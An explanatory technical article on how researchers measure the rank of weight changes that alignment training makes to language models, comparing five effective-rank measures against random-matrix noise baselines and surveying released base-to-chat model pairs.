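# The Rank of the Weight Changes Made by Alignment Training

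## Weight updates, matrix rank and alignment training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Alignment training then uses far less data to turn the base model into a chat model, an assistant that follows instructions, answers in a useful form and declines some harmful requests.

A chat model has the same architecture as its base model, so whatever alignment training taught it must lie in the difference between their weights. Researchers usually examine this difference one weight matrix at a time, and much of their work concerns the rank of each matrix's change, which is the number of independent directions the change uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes the usual intuition that a low-rank change suggests a small, targeted intervention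 and a full-rank change a diffuse one. A low-rank change also takes little memory to train and store. Rank is also part of the dispute over whether alignment is superficial, meaning that it mostly teaches a style of answering.

### The matrices in a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors in turn, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W multiplies an input vector x to produce h = Wx, and each entry of W sets how strongly one input coordinate contributes to one output coordinate.

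A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. In most recent open models, the two blocks together contain seven weight matrices. Altaf lists the shapes below for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Matrix | Block | Job | Shape (outputs × inputs) | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
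| q (query) | attention | builds the vector a token uses to search other tokens | 896 × 896 | 896 |
| k (key) | attention | builds the vector that queries are compared with | 128 × 896 | 128 |
| v (value) | attention | builds the content that flows between tokens | 128 × 896 | 128 |
| o (output) | attention | maps the collected content back to the main vector | 896 × 896 | 896 |
| up | MLP | expands the vector | 4864 × 896 | 896 |
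| gate | MLP | computes a multiplier for each expanded coordinate | 4864 × 896 | 896 |
| down | MLP | compresses the result to the original width | 896 × 4864 | 896 |

The last column gives each matrix's maximum possible rank, which is the length of its shorter side. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers with seven of these matrices each, or 168 in total. The three MLP matrices hold about 88% of the weights in each layer's seven, so a study that covers only attention leaves out most of these weights. Older transformers have no gate matrix, so papers from that period count two MLP matrices per layer.

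### The training stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The optimizer raises the probability that the model assigns to each answer token, usually without training on the prompt tokens. Altaf's SFT runs used 10,000 instruction examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. Developers usually apply DPO after SFT.

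Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from similar comparisons, but developers first use them to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. The language model then generates its own answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score, whatever its source. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study, the AI company Thinking Machines rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly. It estimated that this feedback provides roughly one bit of information per attempted solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides information with every token.

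Released models often pass through several of these stages. The open model OLMo 2 1B, for example, went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, and its developers published checkpoints along the way.

### The weight update and its rank-one pieces

For any stage, or for the whole path from base to chat, the weight update of a matrix is

ΔW = W(after training) − W(before training).

The weight updates from successive training stages add up to the total update. Identifying the correct starting checkpoint is harder than subtracting its weights. Altaf found that the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its apparent base model, so the two do not share an initialization. The actual base model was a later checkpoint that the developers had published on a separate branch. The difference between the two unrelated models still had a spectrum much like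 that of a real update, so measuring its rank alone would not have been enough to detect the wrong base model.

The standard tool for taking ΔW apart is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The σ's, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest and together form the spectrum of the matrix. Given an input x, piece i takes the component of x along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. Each piece is a rank-one matrix. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the pieces themselves "ranks" in *LoX*, a study of safety training, so their "top-ranks" are the pieces with the largest singular values.

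The strict rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This measure is nearly useless for real weight updates because almost every singular value is at least slightly above zero, and Altaf describes real updates as full rank by this standard. Updates differ in how unevenly their energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is distributed. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank that give more weight to large singular values or ignore small ones.

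Truncation keeps the k strongest pieces of a matrix and discards the rest. A theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936 shows that no other matrix of rank k or lower is closer to the original, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

1. Choose any k-dimensional space of outputs that the approximation may use. The best approximation within it is the projection of ΔW onto that space, and the error is whatever energy the projection loses.
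2. The energy it keeps equals c₁σ₁² + c₂σ₂² + …, where cᵢ measures how much of uᵢ lies inside the chosen space. Each cᵢ is between 0 and 1, and together they sum to at most k.
3. With a budget of k and a cap of 1 per direction, the most energy comes from putting a full unit on each of the k largest singular values. That choice is truncation.

A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has a total energy (the sum of their squares) of 110, and its largest rank-one component accounts for 100 of that, about 91%.

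The theorem is about the entries of a matrix, not the model's behavior. The squared difference between entries equals the average squared error in the layer's output only if the inputs are spread equally in all directions, and the vectors inside a trained network are not. A weak direction of ΔW can have a large effect if typical inputs point strongly along it or if later layers amplify its output. So the share of energy that a truncated update keeps is a poor substitute for running the truncated model.

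### Intrinsic dimension

The expectation that fine-tuning needs few directions goes back to an experiment with no SVD in it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wanted to know how many degrees of freedom a learning problem really requires. They froze a network of D weights at its starting point θ₀, drew a random D × d matrix P, and trained only the d numbers z in

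θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The network can then move only within a random d-dimensional slice of its weight space. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and took that d as the problem's intrinsic dimension. In one of their toy cases, 1,000 parameters must satisfy ten separate sum constraints. The solutions fill a 990-dimensional plane, so a random slice needs ten dimensions to intersect it. On handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed a slice of about 750 dimensions.

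Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, using the pretrained weights as θ₀. Tuning RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases took about 200 trainable numbers. Tuning it on a much larger dataset of paired questions took about 800. Bigger models and models with more pretraining tended to need fewer dimensions.

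The 90% bar is somewhat lenient. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' example, full training reaches 85% accuracy, so the slice must reach 76.5%. On a balanced two-way task, guessing gets 50%, so the slice has to recover only about three quarters of what training adds. Some tolerance is unavoidable, though. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under that definition, any bounded set of solutions has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of parameters, and the paper suggests looser variants for practical use.

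A weight update can have low intrinsic dimension and high matrix rank, or the reverse. Intrinsic dimension d counts the trainable numbers for the whole network, while rank is a property of a single matrix. If d = 1, training adjusts only one number, which moves the weights along one fixed random direction. The part of that direction that falls on any given matrix is a random matrix, which has full rank with probability one. An update with one degree of freedom can thus have the highest possible rank in every matrix. Conversely, a rank-one change to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, involves about three million trainable numbers, by Thinking Machines' count.

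Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that training confined to a small random subspace of the weight space can find a good solution. They left open whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the weights in any direction, stays in a space that small.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took the low intrinsic dimension as inspiration for a different guess, that the change in each weight matrix during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". Given the gap between the two notions this was a leap by analogy, and they called it a hypothesis. They built it into the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix W and learns two thin matrices beside it:

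W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has shape r × d_in and B has shape d_out × r, where r is the adapter rank, which the developer fixes before training. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, one for each column of B and matching row of A, so the update has rank at most r. Unlike the pieces of an SVD, these need not be perpendicular. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model begins training unchanged. The constant α sets the scale of the update, and dividing by r keeps the expected size of the first step the same at every rank, as Thinking Machines show.

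An adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, against d_in × d_out for the full matrix. The gate matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4864 × 896 = 4,358,144 entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4864 + 896) = 46,080, or about 1.1% as many. The saving shrinks as r grows, and above rank 756 the adapter is larger than the matrix. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only q and v at rank 4, which cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

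The guess that adapting a model takes only low-rank weight changes held up well on the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. With rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices, where the changes could have had rank up to 12,288, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. It scored 91.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 89.5% for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not expect low rank to be enough for every task. They said that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter on a task in a language absent from pretraining.

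### Three questions about rank

The history above mixes questions that need separate answers.

The rank of a finished update is a property of ΔW alone, so researchers can measure it by taking the SVD of the difference between two checkpoints, without running the model. The result depends on which soft measure of rank they use.

Recovery rank is the smallest k at which the base model plus the update truncated to rank k shows a chosen behavior to within a stated tolerance. To measure it for safety, Perin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on about 65,600 preference examples, then looked for the smallest truncation whose attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model answers) came within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. Six directions per matrix were enough. This result is for one update, one behavior and one tolerance, and mathematical skill or fluent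 dialogue might need many more directions. Perin and colleagues call recovery rank the "effective rank", a term other papers reserve for a soft measure computed from the spectrum alone.

*Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines the adapter rank that training requires as the smallest r at which some choice of A and B brings the loss within a tolerance ε of a target, such as the loss of full fine-tuning. Confusingly, it calls this rank the "intrinsic dimension". The requirement changes with the training data even when the model and the task stay the same. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on one set of school mathematics problems and varied only how the example answers laid out their reasoning. To reach the same training accuracy, the adapters needed about 1.5 million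 trainable numbers when the answers were short programs, and about 5.2 billion when the answers gave the result with no working. The larger figure exceeds the size of the model, which can happen because adapters near full rank have more entries than the matrices they modify.

If truncating a weight update to rank 6 restores a behavior, then a rank-6 adapter on the same matrices could represent the truncated update, though training might not find it. An adapter may also need fewer directions than truncation, because adapter training searches among all updates of rank r, whereas truncation only cuts down an update that full fine-tuning produced without any limit on rank.

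LoRA's success does not imply that full fine-tuning produces low-rank updates, although that is the inference people most often draw from it. Hu and colleagues' evidence on this point came from comparing a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter for the same GPT-3 matrix. Only the strongest direction overlapped substantially, and they suspected that the remaining directions were mostly noise from training. Because this evidence comes from adapters, the rank of an unconstrained update has to be measured on the update itself.

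## How the effective rank of an update is measured

The SVD of a finished update gives a list of singular values for each matrix, 896 of them for most matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Studies of fine-tuning use at least five different measures to reduce such a list to one number, and these measures can differ by a factor of fifty on the same matrix.

### Five measures of one spectrum

Let r be the length of the matrix's shorter side, which is also the number of singular values. The measures use two kinds of share. The energy share of direction i is

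pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²),

and its plain share is

qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

Squaring widens the relative gaps between singular values. In a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the strongest direction holds 50% of the energy (100 out of 199) but only 9% of the plain sum (10 out of 109).

| Measure | Formula | Value for this matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 × σ₁ | 100 |
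| Entropy effective rank (eRank) | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2.0 |

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

1. The threshold count has a cutoff of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. All 100 singular values clear it.
2. For the eRank, the entropy of the plain shares simplifies to ln 109 − (10/109) × ln 10 = 4.48, and e raised to 4.48 is about 88.
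3. For the 90% energy rank, the target is 0.9 × 199 = 179.1. The first direction supplies 100 and each later one supplies 1, so the count needs 80 more directions, 81 in all.
4. The participation ratio equals the squared total energy divided by the sum of the fourth powers, or 199² / 10,099 = 3.92.
5. The stable rank is 199 / 100 = 1.99.

All five measures equal 1 for a rank-one matrix. If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, four of the measures equal k, and the 90% energy rank is about 0.9k. Those four differ from each other only when the nonzero singular values are unequal. None of the five depends on scale, so multiplying an update by a thousand doesn't change any of them.

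Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) introduced the eRank for signal-processing problems in which an algorithm searches for parameter values that make a matrix lose rank. Ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers, so gradient methods cannot minimize it, whereas the eRank varies smoothly. The paper also interprets the eRank using random vectors with variance σᵢ along each direction uᵢ. In a joint expansion of many such vectors, the eRank is the number of coefficients per vector that the expansion must keep for the error to vanish.

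That interpretation fits a weight update imperfectly. If the inputs to ΔW are spread equally in all directions, its outputs have variance σᵢ² along uᵢ, not σᵢ. Applying the same reasoning to the outputs would mean replacing the plain shares q with the energy shares p, which would lower the example's 88 to about 20.

The strict rank of a sum of two matrices never exceeds the sum of their ranks. Roy and Vetterli proved the same rule for the eRank only when both matrices are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and did not know whether it holds in general. When a model is trained with SFT and then DPO, the two updates are not symmetric, so the sum of their eRanks is not a proven upper bound on the eRank of the total update.

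The stable rank comes from work on approximating a large matrix by a random sample of its parts. Rudelson and Vershynin showed in *Sampling from large matrices* that the sample size needed depends on the stable rank, not the strict rank. The stable rank lies between 1 and the strict rank, and small changes to the matrix change it only slightly (*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, 2015). The participation ratio goes back to Bell and Dean in 1970, according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

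### The Rényi family

Three of the five measures belong to one family, which depends on a number α called the order:

R_α = (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pᵣ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

At order 0, every nonzero direction contributes 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the strict rank. The threshold count is the same count with a cutoff. At order 2, the formula becomes 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum and the result approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) contains this derivation for weight matrices. At order 1, the exponent divides by zero, so R₁ is defined as a limit, which equals the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares. For the example matrix, orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity give 100, 20, 3.9 and 2.0.

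Ecologists use the same family of measures to count species (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*). A forest with one dominant tree species and ninety-nine rare ones has a hundred species by a plain count, but only a few if the count weights each species by its abundance. Higher-order measures give more weight to the dominant species.

For any matrix, R_α never increases as α rises. Altaf points out that a stable rank below the threshold count is therefore not a discovery about the update. The participation ratio and the stable rank are even more closely related. The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and its square, so each can be used to bound the other. In the example, the participation ratio of 3.9 is close to its upper limit of 1.99² = 3.96 because a single direction dominates.

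The eRank and the 90% energy rank are outside the family. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy when both use the same shares. The eRank uses plain shares, which are more even than energy shares, so it is even further above the participation ratio.

Del Giudice reviewed orders 1, 2 and infinity as summaries of data sets and recommended order 1 for general use, order 2 for a cautious estimate, and order infinity for almost no purpose, because it depends only on the top value's share of the total. Del Giudice compared three spectra with a total of 4 and a largest value of 2, and the order-infinity measure was 2.0 for all three, although they had two, three and four nonzero values. Similarly, the stable rank cannot distinguish a weight update with a short tail from one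 with a long tail if their top shares match.

Researchers use the names of these measures inconsistently, so a published rank is of little use for comparison without its formula. "Effective rank" often means the eRank, but in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) it means an order-2 measure, chosen because the logarithm in the entropy is awkward to combine with matrix multiplication. Rudelson and Vershynin called the stable rank the "numerical rank", a name that other researchers use for a threshold count. *BoostLoRA* (Anantha, Levato and Price, 2026) reports a "participation ratio" computed from unsquared singular values, (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², which gives 60 on the example matrix instead of 3.9.

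Truncating a matrix to its effective rank can also discard much of its energy. The example matrix has a participation ratio of about 4, but its four strongest directions hold only 52% of the energy, so truncating it to rank 4 would discard nearly half. Del Giudice gives the equivalent warning about data, that a cloud of points can have exactly two effective dimensions without being anything like a flat disc.

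### The noise baseline

Whether a stable rank of 87 out of a possible 896 is low depends on the stable rank of a random matrix of the same shape. That is also below 896, because a random matrix's singular values are not all equal.

Let an m × n matrix have independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and let m be the shorter side. Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that, for large matrices, the squared singular values divided by n fill the interval from (1 − √(m/n))² to (1 + √(m/n))², with a known density. For a square matrix the interval runs from 0 to 4, so the singular values range from near zero to twice the typical size. In a long thin matrix they are close together. The Bai–Yin theorem, which *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) states, adds that the largest of the scaled squared values converges to the upper end of the interval. The stable rank of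 a noise matrix can be calculated from these results.

1. Each of the mn entries contributes 1 to the expected energy, so the total is about mn.
2. The largest singular value is about √m + √n, so the strongest direction holds an energy of about (√m + √n)².
3. The stable rank is the ratio, mn / (√m + √n)².

An m × n matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about mn / (√m + √n)². *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (Thépaut and Verzelen, 2021) contains both parts of this formula, with √m + √n as an upper bound on the average largest singular value. For a square matrix the formula reduces to a quarter of the side length, so an 896 × 896 noise matrix has a stable rank of about 224. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the participation ratio of noise as mn / (m + n).

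| Matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Shape | Stable rank of noise | Participation ratio of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, o | 896 × 896 | 224 (25% of maximum) | 448 (50%) |
| k, v | 128 × 896 | 67 (53%) | 112 (88%) |
| up, gate, down | 4864 × 896, or the reverse | 439 (49%) | 757 (84%) |

A matrix's shape alone can double the stable rank of noise, so raw stable ranks from the q and gate matrices are not comparable. Altaf divides each measure by the maximum rank, averages over all the matrices in a model, and does the same for noise. The noise is the difference between two random initializations of the same model for Altaf's own training runs, and one random Gaussian matrix per weight matrix for released models. The choice of noise hardly matters, since on Qwen2.5-0.5B the two give average stable ranks of 0.436 and 0.434. Averaging the formula's values over the seven matrices of a layer gives 0.43.

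A real update may also contain both noise and a learned change. Thépaut and Verzelen study this harder problem, estimating the effective rank of a hidden matrix when only the sum of that matrix and random noise can be measured. They argue that the participation ratio and effective ranks of higher whole-number order are easier to recover than the eRank. Noise adds many small singular values, which the eRank weights heavily. Their corrections assume that the noise in each entry is independent and has a known variance, a strong assumption for a training run. Fine-tuning studies mostly compare against noise without trying to subtract it.

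### A strong head on a long tail

In October 2026, Altaf applied all five measures to the same updates. The main runs fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instruction examples. Each run made three passes of somewhat under two million tokens each and trained every attention and MLP weight. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, and the gap is how far the update's value falls below the value for noise.

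| Measure | Qwen SFT update | Noise | Gap | SmolLM2 SFT update | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.951 | 0.996 | 5% |
| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.755 | 0.908 | 17% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.439 | 0.659 | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.668 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.354 | 93% |

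The Qwen update uses 97.3% of the available directions by the threshold count, which is hard to distinguish from the 99.6% for noise. The update is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank. Altaf admits to having started with the threshold count and concluded from it that fine-tuning updates were diffuse.

Both numbers are correct. In the Qwen update, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% in noise, and the other leading directions are also much stronger than they would be in noise. After these, the singular values decline slowly over hundreds of directions. Each direction in this tail is weak, but together they hold most of the energy, and nearly all have singular values above 1% of the largest. A count of directions above that threshold therefore includes almost the whole tail, while the stable rank depends only on the top direction's share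 of the energy. The result does not depend on a single outlier. When Altaf removed the strongest direction from every matrix, the stable rank was still lower for the update (0.126) than for noise (0.440).

The ranking of the gaps needs some caution. Noise already scores 99.6% on the threshold count, so that measure has little room to show a difference. Altaf also notes that any spectrum with a heavier head than noise would produce a gap that grows with the order. The finding is the size of the disagreement between measures.

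The noise columns can be checked by calculation. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, about 1.3% of the singular values of a large square random matrix are below 1% of the largest, while random matrices shaped like the thin ones in these models have none that small. Two of the seven matrices per layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B are square, so the average share above that threshold should be 99.6%, exactly as measured. The evidence for the update columns is weaker. They come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who trained models of 0.36 and 0.5 billion weights on a single consumer GPU and is withholding the code while the paper is under review. Repeating the SFT runs with a new seed and a new data sample changed the stable rank by about 0.001 or less, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. The small size of the models is a larger concern, although Altaf found the same pattern in released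 models of up to eight billion weights.

A stable rank far below that of random matrices is weak evidence that an update is special. The pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B are not an update, yet their stable rank of 0.178 is also far below that of random matrices. Altaf therefore treats random matrices as the minimum comparison and adds two stricter ones, the pretrained weights and fine-tunes without alignment content. Altaf does not recommend the stable rank over the other four measures, for much the same reason as Del Giudice.

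The rank chosen for a low-rank adapter is also a poor guide to how evenly training will use the directions it allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on RoBERTa models for three language tasks and raised the adapter rank from 1 to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the learned update grew much more slowly and stayed within a narrow range.

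### Arbitrary cutoffs

The threshold count depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% lowers the measured rank of Altaf's Qwen SFT update from 97.3% to 78.7% of full rank and widens its gap to noise from 2% to 18%. The SmolLM2 update falls from 95.1% to 45.8%, less than half the noise value. In the worked example, moving the cutoff from 10% to 11% cuts the count from 100 to 1. Some studies instead use their numerical software's default tolerance, which depends on the precision of the number format, not the model.

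Counting the singular values above a threshold works well when the spectrum drops sharply at some point. Anantha and colleagues built an update from twenty rounds of training, each confined to its own two directions, so they knew that its rank should be 40. A count with a 1% threshold gave 40. In ordinary fine-tuning, the singular values decline smoothly, so the count depends mostly on where the threshold is set.

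The 90% threshold in the energy rank is just as arbitrary. In the worked example, one direction is enough to reach 50% of the energy, but 80% takes 61 directions and 90% takes 81. Analysts in statistics follow the same convention when they keep enough components to explain 80% or 90% of the variance, which Del Giudice describes as an often arbitrary rule of thumb. Parallel analysis, one of the best-performing alternatives in that field, compares the components with those of random data. For an update, the equivalent is to count the singular values that exceed the largest one in a random matrix with the same shape and energy. Altaf did this for released models and found tens to hundreds of such directions per matrix. This count still needs a reference, but it comes from random matrix theory instead of a round number.

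### Rounding

Developers usually publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant bits. Rounding to bf16 can erase a small update or make its rank look higher than it is.

Small updates are erased because the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers grows roughly in proportion to their size. A stored weight changes only if the update exceeds about half the gap, which is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight's size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives this condition for reinforcement learning. For example, a weight near 0.01 has neighbors about 0.00006 away, so an optimizer step of 0.00002 leaves it unchanged.

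If the training program stores weights only in bf16, each small step is lost. Most programs keep a master copy in the 32-bit format fp32, where small steps accumulate until the bf16 copy changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model with fp32 master weights was trained with reinforcement learning, each step left more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights unchanged. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, call this effect weight sticking and found that it slows reinforcement learning at low learning rates.

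In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. The measured update was an artifact of rounding, so Altaf discarded those runs. In the final runs, which stored the weights in fp32, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Counting the unchanged weights takes one line of code, and it matters most for preference optimization and reinforcement learning because they use low learning rates.

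Rounding errors can inflate the measured rank. Each published checkpoint has its own rounding errors, so subtracting one checkpoint from the other gives the true update plus a small, nearly random matrix. A random matrix has full rank, so even a rank-one update would appear to have hundreds of nonzero singular values. Anantha and colleagues tracked their update in fp32 to avoid this.

For checkpoints that exist only in bf16, Altaf estimates a rounding floor by simulating the rounding errors of both checkpoints and finding the largest singular value of the difference between the errors. By Weyl's inequality, if the true update has rank k, then every singular value of the stored difference after the k-th is at or below that floor. The number of singular values above the floor is therefore a lower bound on the true rank, as long as the simulated errors are at least as large as the real ones.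 They probably are, because when a weight barely moves, both checkpoints round it the same way and the real errors cancel, but the simulation treats the two errors as independent.

In most of the released pairs that Altaf tested, over 90% of the directions are above the floor. The most relevant exceptions are the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, with 13% and 3%. Their updates are 0.4% and 0.3% of the size of the weights, about half the bf16 spacing, and 39% and 52% of their entries are exactly zero. The threshold count still puts both updates above 90% of full rank, but much of that may be due to rounding. Rounding affects the stable rank less, because it largely ignores tiny singular values, but Altaf declines to draw conclusions about preference training from either stage.

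### Whether the checkpoints are related

Every measure above assumes that the second checkpoint was trained from the first, which was not true of the mismatched OLMo 2 1B pair. The difference between those two models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real SFT update measured from the correct base and well below the 0.336 of noise.

The resemblance arises because pretrained weights already have a few strong directions, and the difference between two unrelated sets of weights contains the strong directions of both. The size of the difference, which all five rank measures ignore, would have been a better indication of whether the weights were related. Two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by about 141% of that size, whereas the real SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights. Size is not conclusive, though, because the released mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B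 descends from its base model yet differs from it by 156%.

Altaf checks whether the base model is the right one by computing the cosine similarity between its weights and the tuned model's. The similarity was at least 0.99 for all the pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and for the OLMo stages, once Altaf had found the right base. It was 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist coding and mathematics models, which went through far more training. A value near zero is a clear warning that the base is wrong, but a high value does not identify the exact parent. OLMo 2 1B has three published mid-training runs, and the final SFT model has a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the first two and 0.995 with the third. Altaf chose the third because the developers' documentation describes the others as exploratory, but has not confirmed with the developers why the main release of the base model does not match.

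## The spectra of base-to-chat updates in released models

Released chat models go through longer and more varied training than the small runs Altaf used to compare rank measures. Altaf therefore also measured thirteen pairs of existing public checkpoints. Seven pairs consist of a base model and the instruct (chat) model its developer made from it. Three consist of a general base model and a version specialized in code or mathematics, and the last three cover the successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B.

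All thirteen updates look nearly full rank by the threshold count, which is 91% to 99% of the maximum for the updates and at least 99.3% for noise. By stable rank, the updates are 1.6 to 27 times more concentrated than noise. The tiny DPO update of OLMo 2 1B has both the lowest threshold count and the highest concentration. The table covers the ten pairs outside OLMo. Both rank measures are average fractions of the maximum rank, and the last column is the stable rank of noise divided by that of the update.

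| Release | Update size relative to weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Noise ÷ update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 4.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 9.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 8.5 |
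| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 2.2 |

### The instruct releases

Hugging Face's three SmolLM2 models have updates of similar size, and the stable rank of these updates shows no trend with model size. The middle-sized model has the most concentrated update of any instruct release in the table.

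Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 instruct models are near opposite ends of the range. The 0.5B update is the least concentrated of the seven. Its participation ratio is 0.657, not far below the 0.755 of noise, and its stable rank is almost three times that of Altaf's own SFT update to the same base model. Altaf has no explanation for this. The 1.5B update is only 1.2% of the size of the weights, and bf16 rounding left 14% of its entries at exactly zero. Only 78% of its directions are above the rounding floor, so its threshold count of 96.9% is unreliable.

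The two Qwen3 models fall between these extremes. The update of Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the survey, is about as concentrated as that of SmolLM2-1.7B.

Even the Qwen2.5-0.5B update is clearly not random. On average, each of its matrices has 22 singular values above the largest that noise would produce. Qwen3-8B has 243 per matrix, though its matrices are much larger. A single outlying direction does not explain the low stable ranks, because removing the strongest direction from every matrix raises the stable rank of the instruct updates by 12% to 51% and leaves all of them below the level of noise.

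### Code and mathematics specialists

The specialist models offer a possible test of whether alignment has a distinctive effect on the spectrum. Their training had little to do with making a helpful assistant, so if alignment had such an effect, their spectra should differ from those of the instruct releases in a consistent way. The direction of the difference instead reverses with model size. The update for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, at 0.194, is more concentrated than the instruct update to the same base model, at 0.280. The updates for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 0.191 and 0.200, are much less concentrated than the instruct update to their base model, at 0.051.

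Even a consistent gap would have been hard to interpret, because the specialists and the instruct models differ in both the amount and the content of their training. The specialists' updates are 11 to 130 times larger than the instruct updates to the same base models. Altaf therefore does not treat the comparison as controlled and relies instead on small training runs that use the same number of tokens for each kind of data.

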